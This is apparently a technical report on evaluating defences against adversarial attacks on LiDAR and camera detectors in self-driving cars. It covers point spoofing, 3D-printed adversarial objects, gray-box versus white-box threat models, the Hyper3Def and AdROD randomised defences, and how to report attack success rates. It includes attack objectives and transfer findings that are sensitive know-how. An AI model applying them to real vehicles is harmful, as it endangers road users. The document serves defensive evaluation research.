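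Adaptive spoofing may defeat simple checks even with few points. Hallyburton and colleagues consider filters that remove isolated points, loose clusters or points beyond the sensor's range. They argue that an attacker can evade these filters by imitating the outline of a real object, or by keeping the fake points consistent from one scan to the next. They cite the general literature on adaptive attacks but don't test the claim, and their paper is about estimating which areas a sensor can see, not detecting objects. The argument is convincing for these filters, since a compact cluster at a normal distance would pass all of them. It is less clear that the argument holds for CARLO and LOP, because an outline made of 150 points still lets most of the beams through.

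### Physical objects that mislead the detector

An attacker can avoid the limits of spoofing by placing a specially shaped object on the road or on a car. Teams have used different shapes, detectors and sensors, so their results are hard to compare. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard test.

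The attacker starts with a roughly spherical object, 162 corner points joined by triangles, and places it on the roof of a car. Software calculates where the sensor's beams would hit it and inserts the resulting points into the scan. The attacker then adjusts the corners to solve a problem of the form

$$\min_{M}\; \sum_{X}\sum_{k} \mathrm{IoU}(b_k,\, b_{car})\;\sigma(s_k) \;+\; \lambda\,\phi(M)$$

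Here M is the shape, b_k is a predicted box, σ(s_k) is its confidence, and b_car is the real box. The term φ penalises rough surfaces, which would be hard to make. The sum runs over many scans because one object has to work in all of them. The object's size, smoothness and position now define the attacker's capability, instead of a number of points.

The protocol optimises the shape on KITTI's training scans and tests it on other scans, then repeats the test in CARLA, a driving simulator. Cheng and colleagues define the success rate as the fall in AP divided by the original AP, so it does not measure the share of cars hidden. The table shows this rate for cars on KITTI, in per cent, when the attacker has the detector's weights. PhyAdv is a 2020 method.

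| Detector | Plain sphere | PhyAdv | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 26.29 | 36.25 | 43.95 |
| PointRCNN | 15.34 | 22.35 | 35.22 |
| PV-RCNN | 21.50 | 6.99 | 31.98 |
| Voxel-RCNN | 11.16 | 21.47 | 29.79 |
| SECOND | 9.62 | 12.66 | 17.45 |

The unoptimised sphere causes much of the damage, so any test of a defence should include it. Including it also shows when PhyAdv's search for a more harmful shape has failed. On PV-RCNN, the optimised shape is only a third as harmful as the sphere PhyAdv started from, so a tester who ran PhyAdv alone would have judged PV-RCNN the most robust of the five detectors.

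When Cheng and colleagues moved the objects to simulated scans, the optimised shape was no better than the sphere against PV-RCNN, Voxel-RCNN and SECOND, but it remained effective against PointPillars. In a simulated scenario where another car cuts in, mAP was 0.61 without an object, 0.58 with the sphere and 0.33 with the optimised shape.

To check the simulation against reality, an object was 3D-printed, put on a small car and scanned with a real LiDAR. This was only a demonstration, with no success rate. The formal protocol leaves out real-world tests because they are expensive and not standardised. The simulation sets the reflectance of every point to zero, so it can't show how the object's material affects the result.

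Cheng and colleagues tested no defences, but the design of CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and ADoPT suggests that they would not catch a printed object. Such an object stops laser beams, casts a shadow and stays in place from one scan to the next, so it breaks none of the rules these defences enforce. If it makes the detector miss the car beneath it, there is also no bounding box for them to check.

Some physical objects are instead meant to create false detections. One of the attacks that Xiao and colleagues used shapes a small roadside object so that PointRCNN draws a car-sized box around it. Most of that box is empty, which a plausibility check can detect. LOP raised AP under this attack from 61.59 to between 70.82 and 72.84 per cent. The researchers ran only the digital stage of the attack, without printing the object, and the attack was not designed to fool LOP.

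## When a defence may count on secrecy

A gray-box test adds the assumption that the attacker doesn't know the defence. This is much harder to check than the limits on a spoofer's points, which come from equipment that researchers can measure. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on how well a manufacturer can keep the defence secret and on what happens when the secret gets out.

### The argument for gray-box tests

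Liu and colleagues designed and tested DAFAR, a defence for image classifiers, mainly against gray-box attackers. In their paper, they argue for the assumption from three premises.

1. Companies keep their software confidential and sell it as a packaged product.
2. An attacker in a real setting will therefore find it difficult to get all the information about the model and its defences.
3. DAFAR's extra parts are a plug-in, which the operator can install or remove without affecting the model's performance, so they don't belong in the threat model.

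The first two premises are plausible for a car, whose software is harder to inspect than a research group's public code. But packaging hides the detector as well as the defence. If the packaging works, the attacker has neither and the right test is black-box, whereas an attacker who gets past it probably gets both. A gray-box test is justified only if there is a reason why the detector would leak and the defence would not.

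A gray-box attacker, who knows the detector but not the defence, can be realistic, at least for a while. A manufacturer might start from a public detector, such as PointPillars with its published weights, and add its own filter. Or an attacker might have a version of the software from before the manufacturer added the defence.

The third premise is weaker. A plug-in that is easy to remove still processes every scan while it is installed, so it is part of the system the attacker has to fool. A better argument, which Liu and colleagues don't make, is that a manufacturer could replace a leaked plug-in, much as a user replaces a leaked password. Replacing a defence is harder, though, because the new one needs design, safety testing and a software update for every vehicle.

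### Kerckhoffs's principle and cars on public sale

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures the machine and its manual. Only the key may be secret, because it is the one part that users can change quickly. Zhang and colleagues cite this principle as their reason for giving the attacker access to the defence.

Anyone can buy a car and take it apart, so an attacker doesn't have to capture one. In *Dynamic Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) say an attacker could obtain a detector by extracting it from the vehicle's memory, or by tricking or pressuring the manufacturer's employees. They don't estimate how often either method would succeed, and encrypted hardware could make extraction harder.

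The size of the fleet matters more than the expense. If 300,000 cars run the same detector and the same defence, an attacker who extracts them from one car can plan attacks on all the others. The manufacturer therefore has to keep the secret in every car for as long as the software is in use. Updates shorten that time, but retraining from the old weights may leave the detector similar enough for an old attack to work, as the experiments on SHIELD's networks suggested.

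Publication also makes a defence hard to keep secret. For example, Liu and colleagues list the layers of DAFAR's networks and explain how to train them, so anyone can build a close copy. A gray-box test of a published defence therefore measures its protection against attackers who haven't read the paper.

### Do attackers need the weights?

The last argument against relying on secrecy is that some attacks work without the target's weights. Zhang and colleagues tested this by computing attacks on each of their eight KITTI detectors and applying them to the other seven, for 56 source-target pairs. The table shows mAP ratios in per cent, where lower numbers mean more damage, and the averages are arithmetic means of their figures.

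| Attack | Direct, all eight detectors | Transferred, all 56 pairs | Best source | Best source on its seven targets | Direct, same seven targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting, 10 cm | 47.3 | 72.1 | PointRCNN | 58.3 | 52.0 |
| Removing, 2 per cent | 62.5 | 61.3 | PDV | 49.1 | 64.6 |
| Adding, 164 points | 81.9 | 87.9 | PDV | 71.0 | 84.4 |

An attacker who removes points gains nothing on average from having the target's weights. Deletions computed on PDV damaged each of the other seven detectors more than deletions computed on that detector itself. Points added using PDV's gradients also did more damage than direct attacks to six of the seven, and equal damage to 3DSSD. PDV probably relies on points that any detector needs to recognise a car.

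An attacker wouldn't know in advance that PDV is the best source, but could find out by practising on public detectors, because PDV was best for all seven targets in both attacks.

Secrecy helps more against shifted points. On average, shifts computed on another detector did much less damage than shifts computed on the target itself. Most of this difference disappears for the average target when the shifts are computed on PointRCNN, but not for PointPillars, which withstood shifts from every other detector well.

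These transfers are probably easier than a real attack, because all eight detectors were trained on the same KITTI scans and a manufacturer would use private data. But the attack still worked when the shifts were computed on detectors trained on Waymo, with an average mAP ratio of 64.5 per cent on KITTI.

The target models had no defence, so the experiments show how much keeping the weights secret protects a model, but not how much a secret defence would add. A fixed rotation would probably add little protection against deletions, since it barely changed the scores even when the attacker didn't know about it.

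### A secret design, a secret setting and a fresh draw

A defence can keep several things secret, and they don't last equally well. Rotation is a convenient example.

In the first case, every car turns its scans by 22.5 degrees and nobody outside the company knows. The secret is the design itself, which can be revealed in one sentence. For PointPillars, disclosing it would remove almost all of the rotation's benefit.

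Suppose the attacker knows about the rotation but not the angle, which the manufacturer sets separately for each car. The angle is then like Kerckhoffs's key, because it is secret and a software update can change it. But it is a very short key. There are only 901 angles between −45 and 45 degrees in steps of a tenth of a degree, about as many as a ten-bit key allows, and an attack computed for one angle may well work at nearby angles.

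The car's behaviour may also reveal the angle. A clockwise turn can push a distant car on the right out of PointPillars' range, while one at the same distance on the left stays inside it. Someone who could see the list of boxes could estimate the angle from the missing cars.

Finally, if the car draws a new random angle for every scan, the attacker cannot extract the angle beforehand, and learning the angle of one scan doesn't help with the next. But the range of possible angles is part of the design, so the attacker can sample angles from it and optimise the attack's average effect across them, using expectation over transformation. Randomness therefore removes only the part of an attack that depends on a particular angle, and the attacker can still exploit any weakness common to most angles.

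Drawing a new angle for each scan still has an advantage over a fixed hidden angle when an attack has to work over several scans. For example, a roadside object might make the detector report a false car at half of all angles. If each car has its own fixed angle, half the cars detect the false car in every scan. With a new angle for each scan, every car detects it about half the time, and the chance that it appears in six given scans in a row is 1 in 64. Tracking software that waits for six consecutive detections, as Xiao and colleagues describe, would ignore most of these appearances. An object that worked at 90 per cent of angles would be detected in all six scans 53 per cent of the time, so the defence depends on how well the attacker can average over angles.

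### Hyper3Def: a detector drawn at run time

Xu and colleagues apply the fresh draw to the detector itself. Their defence, Hyper3Def, uses a hypernetwork, which is a neural network whose output is the weights of another network. The hypernetwork Ψ has fixed weights Ω and turns a random vector z into a new version of PointPillars:

$$\Theta_m = \Psi(z_m \mid \Omega), \qquad z_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad m = 1,\dots,M$$

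In use, the defence works as follows.

1. The car draws four vectors of 256 random numbers, and the hypernetwork turns each into weights for six of PointPillars' convolutional layers. The other layers keep their original weights.
2. The four new detectors and the original one all process the scan.
3. The system groups the new detectors' car boxes by position, discards groups with fewer than two boxes, and merges each remaining group into one box by averaging positions and sizes and voting on the heading.
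4. If a merged box overlaps a box from the original detector, the system uses the original's more accurate coordinates. The original detector can therefore correct a box but can't add or delete one.

Generating four detectors takes about 1.2 milliseconds on a workstation, while training one from scratch takes about ten hours.

A hypernetwork trained only for accuracy could learn to ignore z and produce the same good detector every time, which would leave nothing secret. Xu and colleagues therefore add a penalty for similarity between the generated weights:

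$$L_{sim} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{m<n} \exp\big(S_{cos}(\Theta_m, \Theta_n)\big)$$

where S_cos is the cosine similarity. They also show each generated detector a differently rotated, flipped or otherwise altered copy of the training scan.

The evaluation used three attacks on 154 KITTI scans. One hides a car by placing three pieces of cardboard above it, another hides it with 200 laser points, and the third creates a fake car with 100 laser points. The cardboard attack only queries the detector, while the laser attacks use its gradients. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

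| System and what the attacker has | Hiding with cardboard | Hiding with laser points | Fake car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended PointPillars | 64.90 | 69.48 | 65.58 |
| Hyper3Def, original detector only | 5.19 | 3.90 | 4.24 |
| Hyper3Def, one earlier generated detector | 9.24 | 4.75 | 17.25 |
| Hyper3Def, original detector and hypernetwork | 14.29 | 6.69 | 24.19 |
| Four fixed detectors, all known | 55.84 | 45.40 | 46.53 |

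The second row is a gray-box test and the fourth a white-box test with an unknown seed. Knowing the hypernetwork makes the fake-car attack almost six times as successful, so reporting only the gray-box figures would have made Hyper3Def look far better than it is. The white-box attack success rates are still low, and well below those for four fixed detectors trained separately, which suggests that most of the protection comes from the changing draw and less from using several detectors.

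Attacks that create fake cars benefit most from knowledge of the hypernetwork. Xu and colleagues explain that creating a car only requires points in the shape of one, whereas hiding a car requires points that suit the existing scan. Their measurements on clean data suggest another reason. In an average pair of generated detectors, both miss 43 per cent of the cars that either misses, but both report 70 per cent of the false boxes that either reports. The detectors therefore share more of their false boxes than of their misses, and an attacker who averages over detectors drawn from the hypernetwork can exploit the errors they share.

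The white-box attack may not be the strongest possible. The attacker generates a set of detectors with the hypernetwork and averages their gradients, but the paper doesn't give the size of the set or indicate whether the attacker draws a new set at each step. If the set is small and fixed, the perturbation could overfit to those detectors and be less effective against the ones the car draws later.

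The road tests are less informative about secrecy, because Xu and colleagues planned the attacks on the original detector. A version called Hyper3Def+, which first checks for signs of an attack, found the hidden car in five of seven successful attacks on a stationary LiDAR, and in eight of eleven when the team moved the sensor. On another team's vehicle, it found the car at all six positions where the attack had worked. These are small gray-box tests, and the attacker could have done better with access to the hypernetwork.

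A changing detector also gives no special protection against attacks that don't use a detector. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that injecting a recorded car into the scan may make Hyper3Def ineffective, though they consider this attack hard to carry out. Sun and colleagues' copied-car attack doesn't use a detector either, so a test of Hyper3Def should include it.

### The cost of Hyper3Def, and a camera version

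Hyper3Def barely lowers clean accuracy. AP for cars falls from 83.37 to 83.01 per cent, although it would be 73.31 without the original detector's coordinates. Computing time is a bigger problem. On an Nvidia Orin, a computer built for vehicles, processing one scan takes 80 milliseconds without the defence and 248 with it. Hyper3Def+ reduces this to 132 milliseconds when there is no attack, but takes 265 during one. Xu and colleagues estimate that two Orins would process about 15 scans a second in normal driving. By the same arithmetic, two Orins would process fewer than eight a second during an attack, while a typical LiDAR produces ten.

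Four of the same researchers have since worked on a purifier that needs less computation. *Depth Priors-informed Purification Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has low computing requirements and gives protection comparable to that of neural-network methods. If it treats every scan in the same way, however, it lacks the fresh random draw, and its score will depend on whether the attacker knew about the defence.

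*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to 2D camera detectors. It reduces the hypernetwork from 635 million parameters to about 10 million by generating only a small correction to the original weights. The random vector also determines how pixels are shuffled within small blocks of the image, and each generated detector learns to process images shuffled in its own way. A stop-sign attack succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when only the weights were changed, and 19.5 per cent when shuffling was added.

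Wu and colleagues give their strongest attacker everything except the random vectors in use. A patch made with only the original detector succeeded against the full system 19.5 per cent of the time. When the attacker used the generator and averaged over two generated detectors, the rate rose to 25.7 per cent, but averaging over ten gave only 15.3 per cent. They attribute the drop to one patch having to fool more detectors at once. But the full system also uses ten detectors, and a larger sample gives a better estimate of the average, so a thorough search shouldn't do worse with ten than with two. The patch made with ten fooled even the undefended detector only 22.2 per cent of the time, compared with 62.1 per cent for the patch made with two. The search was probably too weak, so 25.7 per cent is better read as a lower limit on what an informed attacker could achieve.

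The protection takes a lot of computation here too. On an older vehicle computer, the version that runs all the time processes 5.4 images a second, compared with 66.9 without the defence. A version that switches on when a tracked object suddenly disappears averages 13.9 images a second during an attack.

### What to give the attacker when the detector changes

For Hyper3Def and AdROD, a white-box attacker should have the original detector, the generator and its weights, the distribution of the random vectors, the rules for combining boxes, and any detectors from earlier draws. All of these are stored in the car or pass through its memory. The attacker shouldn't have the vectors for the coming scan, because they don't exist when the attacker plans the attack.

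This exemption applies only if the car draws new vectors faster than an attacker can extract the current detectors, compute an attack and carry it out. Xu and colleagues estimate that this takes an attacker at least several minutes, and even a car that changes detectors only every few dozen scans would do so within seconds. The vectors must also be unpredictable. Developers often fix the random seed so that they can repeat an experiment, and a car shipped with that setting would draw the same detectors as every other car in the fleet.

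An attacker's reported success rate should never fall when the attacker knows more. Hyper3Def+ uses one hypernetwork for the detectors and another for the attack check. Hiding with laser points succeeded 10.39 per cent of the time when the attacker had both hypernetworks and the original detector, but 21.43 per cent when the attacker had only the original detector and the check's hypernetwork. Xu and colleagues rightly use the higher figure in their comparisons.

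### What a gray-box score can support

A gray-box score measures only how much damage a particular attack, planned on the undefended detector, does to the defended system. This is useful for judging the threat from people who download a public detector and attack code but don't know what defence a manufacturer has added.

A bad gray-box score is enough to reject a defence, because an attacker who knows more could use the same perturbation. But a defence that scores well may still be vulnerable, even to attackers who know nothing about it, because deletions computed on another model can do more damage than those computed on the target model.

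Together, gray-box and white-box scores show how much of a defence's benefit depends on secrecy. Once the attacker knew the defence, rotation kept less than 1 per cent of its gain in PointPillars' mAP ratio. Hyper3Def kept 67 per cent of its reduction in the success rate of fake-car attacks, 85 per cent for hiding with cardboard and 96 per cent for hiding with laser points. A gray-box ranking alone can't show these differences and could easily place a fixed rotation above a method that would still work after a leak.

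A manufacturer that relies on a gray-box score also has to explain how it would notice a leak and how quickly it could replace the secret. Hyper3Def can replace its detectors in milliseconds. Replacing a leaked fixed filter requires a new design and an update to every car, and the white-box score applies until a car is updated.

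## What to measure and what to report

Readers can compare a defence's gray-box and white-box scores only if the tester calculated both the same way. This is usually easy to check for mAP, but studies use "attack success rate" to mean at least four different quantities.

### What counts as a successful attack

Suppose a test set contains 100 cars and the detector finds 80 of them on clean scans. Under attack it finds 50 of those 80 and none of the other 20. If every missed car counts as a success for the attacker, the success rate is 50 per cent, but the same rule gives 20 per cent even without an attack. If only the cars found on clean scans count, the success rate is 30 out of 80, or 37.5 per cent.

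Chandorkar and colleagues leave out objects that the detector misses on clean data, because including them inflates the attack success rate. They also count an attack as successful if the detector still reports the object with the right class but with a confidence below 0.15, since planning software typically ignores detections with a confidence below 0.10 or 0.15. If 10 of the 50 remaining cars in the example fall below 0.15, the rate rises to 40 out of 80, or 50 per cent. If six more lie between 0.15 and 0.20, a threshold of 0.20 gives a rate of 57.5 per cent for the same boxes.

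The confidence threshold should apply to the clean scans too. Otherwise a car with a confidence of 0.12 both before and after the attack counts as a successful attack, although the attack did nothing to it. If four of the ten low-confidence cars were like this, leaving them out would give a success rate of 36 out of 76, or 47.4 per cent.

In their own experiments the threshold made little difference. Averaged over four detectors, the success rate for shifted points was 70.2 per cent at thresholds of 0.10 and 0.15, 72.4 at 0.20 and 74.2 at 0.25. On Waymo, their rate differed from the standard one by at most 2 percentage points at 0.15 and by up to 7 at 0.20. This probably doesn't show that the denominator is unimportant, because the standard rate in this comparison probably also left out objects the detectors missed without an attack. The detectors had clean mAPs between 58 and 72 on Waymo,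 so they presumably missed many objects, and counting those as successes should have raised the rate by more than 2 points.

The attack success rate also depends on how much the predicted box must overlap the real one (the IoU threshold) to count as correct. In *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) built an object that stands next to a car and makes camera-based detectors lose or misplace the car. Its success rate against BEVFormer was 24.5 per cent at an IoU threshold of 0.3, 32.2 per cent at 0.5 and 46.7 per cent at 0.7. A box that the attack has shifted half a metre sideways may still count as correct at 0.3 but not at 0.7.

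The choice of IoU threshold can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Li and colleagues tested their object against BEVDet, another camera-based detector, and compared it with an earlier method that puts a flat patch on the car itself. At a threshold of 0.1, their object succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time and the patch 40.5 per cent, but at 0.7 the patch led by 75.9 to 72.0 per cent. They argue that failures at low thresholds are more serious, because the detector then places no box anywhere near the car. That is reasonable, but readers can judge the argument only if a report gives the success rate at several thresholds.

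Cheng and colleagues define success rate as the relative loss of AP, which depends on how they compare the boxes. One of their rooftop objects had a success rate of 44.26 per cent against PointPillars when they compared boxes in 3D, but only 23.58 per cent when they compared the boxes' outlines on the ground. The ground outlines ignore errors in height, which evidently accounted for much of the loss in 3D AP.

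| Study | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Chandorkar and colleagues | of the objects found on clean data, the share that the detector misses, misclassifies or reports with a confidence below 0.15 |
| Li and colleagues | 1 minus (cars found beside the adversarial object ÷ cars found beside a harmless one) |
| Cheng and colleagues | fall in AP ÷ original AP |
| Xiao and colleagues | forged cars that the detector reports ÷ attempts to forge one |

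Adding a defence can also distort the attack success rate, because it changes the denominator, the number of cars detected on clean data. In the example, the undefended detector goes from 80 cars to 50, a success rate of 37.5 per cent. Suppose a defended system finds only 50 cars on clean data, mostly the easy ones, and 45 under attack. Its success rate is only 10 per cent, yet under attack it finds fewer cars than the undefended detector. Using the same list of cars for both systems avoids this. If the 45 cars are all among the 80 that the undefended detector found on clean data, the defended system misses 35 of those 80, or 43.8 per cent.

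### Ratios and raw scores

The mAP ratio, which divides a model's score under attack by its own clean score, has the same weakness. When Zhang and colleagues trained PointRCNN against added points, its mAP fell from 72.62 to 36.93 on clean data and from 56.80 to 30.35 under attack. The ratio still rose from 78.2 to 82.2 per cent, so by this measure the training made PointRCNN more robust. Dividing the trained model's score under attack by the original detector's clean score gives 41.8 per cent, which is fairer because it includes the loss of clean accuracy.

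Comparisons between detectors need raw scores as well as percentage drops. In Chandorkar and colleagues' experiments on nuScenes, shifting points cut the AP for cars by 10.0 per cent for PointPillars and by 38.9 per cent for FocalFormer3D. But PointPillars had a clean mAP of 35.9 and FocalFormer3D had one of 70.5, so FocalFormer3D could still be the better detector under attack.

The report should even include the formula for AP. Xiao and colleagues average the precision at eleven recall levels (0, 0.1, ..., 1) instead of taking the area under the whole curve. For the scene with four cars and five predictions near the start of this report, the area method gives an AP of 68.75 on clean data and 22.5 under attack, a ratio of 32.7 per cent. The eleven-level method gives 68.2 and 24.5, a ratio of 36.0 per cent. This three-point difference is larger than the gap between many defences in the literature.

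### Confidence, heading, distance and vulnerable road users

Chandorkar and colleagues object to judging robustness by mAP alone. They attacked two pillar-based detectors, the older PointPillars and the recent PillarNeSt, and two voxel-based ones, the older CenterPoint and the recent FocalFormer3D, on nuScenes and Waymo. Four of the five attacks use the detector's weights. Three of these add, shift or remove points, and the fourth disturbs the features inside the network, weakening those that contribute most to detection and strengthening the rest. The fifth attack, LiDAttack, is black-box.

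The table gives the relative fall in AP on nuScenes, in per cent, for cars and then for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists together.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Adding | Shifting | Removing | Disturbing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 35.9 | 85.4 / 36.5 | 10.0 / 23.9 | 25.9 / 17.7 | 8.6 / 26.1 |
| PillarNeSt | 66.9 | 32.2 / 54.8 | 20.2 / 38.9 | 24.6 / 41.1 | 8.0 / 19.4 |
| CenterPoint | 58.0 | 3.9 / 21.9 | 65.5 / 85.8 | 15.1 / 31.7 | 16.6 / 41.9 |
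| FocalFormer3D | 70.5 | 7.8 / 31.8 | 38.9 / 81.5 | 20.6 / 34.8 | 17.5 / 30.1 |

In 14 of the 16 combinations, people on foot or on two wheels fared worse than cars. With FocalFormer3D and shifted points, their loss was more than twice that of cars. Many of the defence studies in earlier sections report results only for cars, which could make a defence look better than it is for the people most likely to die in a collision.

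No single attack is enough to rank the detectors. CenterPoint lost little AP when points were added but most of it when points were shifted, while PointPillars showed the opposite pattern. Chandorkar and colleagues chose the attacks so that each detector would face at least one suited to its design. Defences also need to be tested against different kinds of attack, since one that blocks added points may do nothing about shifted ones.

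Their evidence is weaker for the conclusion that the models are robust to black-box attacks. LiDAttack never lowered AP by more than 2.6 per cent on nuScenes, but in *LiDAR-SHIELD* it lowered SECOND's mAP on KITTI from 70.43 to 52.51, a loss of about a quarter. The two results don't conflict, because the detector, the dataset and probably the settings differ, but a small loss under one black-box attack can't support a conclusion about black-box attacks in general.

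AP also stays the same when an attack lowers confidence without changing the ranking of the boxes, for example by halving every box's confidence. A planner that ignores boxes below a fixed confidence could still miss many cars. Chandorkar and colleagues therefore also report the average fall in confidence. For cars detected by FocalFormer3D, shifting points lowered confidence by 59.2 per cent and AP by 38.9 per cent. Removing points lowered AP by 20.6 per cent but confidence by only 2.5 per cent.

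For the boxes that remained correct, they measured errors in position, size and heading, and found that heading was affected most. When they removed points, FocalFormer3D made relatively few wrong predictions, but the surviving boxes often pointed in a badly wrong direction. If a car is moving at 10 metres per second and the detector gets its heading wrong by 15 degrees, a planner that extrapolates two seconds ahead in that direction expects the car more than 5 metres to the side of where it will be. The mAP on nuScenes doesn't register this error because it compares only the centres of boxes.

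These errors need to be reported with the number of surviving boxes. Under the attack on internal features, CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D lost a good deal of AP but placed the remaining boxes quite accurately. This may be because the attack removed the boxes for difficult objects and left those for easy ones, in which case a small average error is not evidence of robustness.

Distance is the last factor on their list that bears directly on safety. They sorted objects into three ranges, 0–20, 20–35 and 35–50 metres from the vehicle. Most attacks had less effect on the detection of nearby objects, which have more LiDAR points, but attacks that shift points or disturb features worked about equally well at every distance. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers 20 metres in 1.4 seconds, so a defence that restores detection only for distant cars would improve mAP without preventing the most urgent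 collisions.

Chandorkar and colleagues report no results for defences in their main experiments, but all of these measures work equally well for a defended system. The measures require little extra work because they use boxes that the tester has already computed.

### A harmless object for comparison

An object next to a car may hide part of the car from the camera, whatever the object's shape or colour. To measure how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the adversarial design, Li and colleagues ran each test without an object, with a plain grey cylinder, and with the adversarial object. The adversarial object starts as the same cylinder, and the attacker then optimises its shape and surface. The table gives mAP in per cent on the nuScenes validation set.

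| Detector | No object | Grey cylinder | Adversarial object | Share of the loss due to the cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 30.86 | 27.54 | 15.97 | 22 |
| BEVDet4D | 31.38 | 28.83 | 18.38 | 20 |
| BEVFormer | 37.03 | 35.20 | 20.97 | 11 |

Harmless objects can account for a larger share of the loss. With ten cylinders placed randomly around the vehicle, BEVDet's mAP fell to 21.47 before any optimisation. With ten adversarial objects it fell to 3.42, and the harmless objects account for about a third of that loss. Li and colleagues criticise an earlier attack, Adv3D, because the two artificial cars it inserts into each camera view hide so much of the scene that scores drop sharply before the attack begins.

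The middle column is the right target for a defence. If a purifier raised BEVDet's score with the adversarial object from 15.97 to 27.54, it would have removed the entire effect of the adversarial design. The remaining 3.3-point loss would come from the cylinder blocking the camera's view. But if the purifier also raised the score with the grey cylinder, part of its benefit would come from better detection of hidden cars, which is useful but unrelated to attacks. A test with only clean and attacked images can't distinguish these cases.

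The way the software draws the object also affects the attack's measured success rate. When Li and colleagues ignored the other vehicles that should have partly hidden the object, the success rate against BEVDet at an IoU of 0.3 was 61.3 per cent, compared with 45.4 per cent when they drew the scene properly. A defence tested on the unrealistic images would face an attack that no real object could carry out.

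The plain sphere in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues is the same kind of control for LiDAR, and random shifts could be one for attacks on individual points. If random shifts of up to 10 centimetres lowered mAP by 3 points and an optimised attack lowered it by 60, noise alone would account for very little of the damage.

### Driving tests

All of these measures score single scans or images, but a car brakes or steers based on many in a row. In a closed-loop test, complete driving software controls a simulated car, and the car's movements determine what its sensors record next. Xiao and colleagues ran closed-loop tests of their defence, the local objectness predictor (LOP), with Baidu's Apollo 6.0.0 and the LGSVL simulator. They used a single-lane road and a city street with random traffic.

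In tests of individual detections, copies of partly hidden real cars fooled Apollo in 53.66 per cent of attempts without the LOP defence and in none with it. LOP increased detection time from 33 to 42 milliseconds, which reduced the rate from about 30 to 24 scans a second.

The driving tests of LOP used five forged cars, each of which had fooled a detector in at least one scan, inserted into 15 test drives. Harsh braking meant that the software stopped the car in less than a second with no real obstacle ahead. This happened in two of the 15 drives without LOP and in none with it.

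Even without a defence, 13 of the 15 drives had no harsh braking, although every forgery had already fooled a detector. This is probably because Apollo's tracking software ignores objects that appear only briefly. A success rate for single scans can therefore greatly overstate how often an attack leads to an emergency stop. But a count of harsh braking would miss another harm that Xiao and colleagues describe, in which an attacker keeps a car waiting at a green light by forging a vehicle in front of it.

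The difference between two cases of harsh braking and none is weak evidence that LOP has an effect. If LOP had no effect and the true rate of harsh braking were 2 in 15, there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of seeing none in 15 drives. To show a fall from 13 per cent to nearly zero with some confidence, the researchers would need several times as many drives, which are easy to run in a simulator.

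More importantly, the researchers made the copied cars without taking LOP into account, and they ran their adaptive attack only on recorded KITTI scans. A driving test with that attack would show whether enough forgeries get past the defence for long enough to affect the car. The attacker would have to place the points so that both the detector and LOP accept them in scan after scan as the car approaches, which is harder than doing so in a single scan. The tracker may help the defence more than the single-scan results suggest.

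Closed-loop tests also account for the effects of a defence's mistakes. Xiao and colleagues argue that LOP will rarely make the tracker drop a real object, because the object must first be missing for many scans. They estimate the chance at less than 0.1 per cent, which is too optimistic if they treated the scans as independent. A system that wrongly deletes a distant van in one scan will probably do so again a tenth of a second later, when the van looks almost the same.

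### What a report should contain

A trustworthy report on a defence lets readers determine which system the attacker used to search for adversarial inputs, how thorough that search was, and how much the defence degrades performance when there is no attack.

- The attacker's knowledge, item by item. For each attack, state whether the attacker has the detector's weights, the existence, design and parameters of the defence, the random seed and the training data. The words "white-box" and "gray-box" can't replace this list, since studies use both in several senses.
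- The attacker's capability and budget. State which changes the attacker can make, how large they may be, in which unit, and over how many scans. For attacks with real equipment, give the sensor and the measurements behind the limits.
- Five scores from the same scans. These are the clean scores of the undefended detector and of the defended system, the undefended detector's score under attack, and the defended system's gray-box and white-box scores. Give them as raw AP for each class as well as mAP.
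- The search. Name the loss, the number and size of the steps, the number of restarts and the range of budgets. If the defence draws random numbers, also state how many draws the attacker averages at each step.
- Checks for gradient masking. At a minimum, include a one-step attack, a transfer attack, random changes within the budget, and a budget large enough to destroy the scene.
- The cost in ordinary driving. Report false boxes and wrongly deleted objects per scan, and the delay on a computer of the kind the vehicle carries. For defences that do more work when they suspect an attack, give the longest delay as well as the average.
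- Code and data. Publish the defended system as tested, its weights, the attack, and the settings that reproduce the main results.

The result of a PGD attack depends partly on its random starting point. A restart runs the attack again from a different starting point, and the tester keeps the most damaging result for each scan. If a single run had a 50% chance of finding a damaging shift for a particular car, and the runs were independent, the chance of all five runs missing it would be 1 in 32.

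A budget sweep repeats the attack at several budgets, such as 2, 5, 10 and 20 centimetres. If the score rises anywhere as the budget grows, the tester can correct the curve by reusing the smaller budget's perturbation at the larger one. The tester should also report the original numbers, because they are evidence of a poor search.

With 40 steps, five restarts and four budgets, the 3,769 KITTI validation scans require about three million gradient computations, which may be too many for a slow purifier. A sensible compromise is to run a standard attack on all the scans, and the attack with every restart and budget on a few hundred chosen at random. If the more thorough attack lowers the score on that sample, the standard attack's score on all the scans is too high by a similar amount.

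Publishing the attacked scans lets anyone check the original scores. But running a new defence on them is a gray-box test, because the attacker computed the perturbations before that defence existed. Public scans will therefore tend to favour defences that merely disrupt old perturbations. To rank defences fairly, a benchmark has to publish the attack's code and require each developer to adapt it to their own defence.

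### A model report for PointPillars with rotation

Zhang and colleagues' gray-box and white-box experiments on rotated scans provide enough information for about half of such a report. The scores under attack are their mAP ratios multiplied by the clean mAP of 67.22. Entries marked "blank" still need an experiment or a published figure.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector and data | PointPillars, 3,769 KITTI validation scans |
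| Defence | turns every scan 22.5 degrees clockwise before detection |
| Gray-box attacker | has the detector's weights, doesn't know about the rotation |
| White-box attacker | has the detector's weights and knows the rotation and its angle; the defence has no random seed |
| Capability and budget | edits the recorded scan, moving each point by up to 10 cm; can't add or delete points |
| Equipment that could do this on a road | **blank** |
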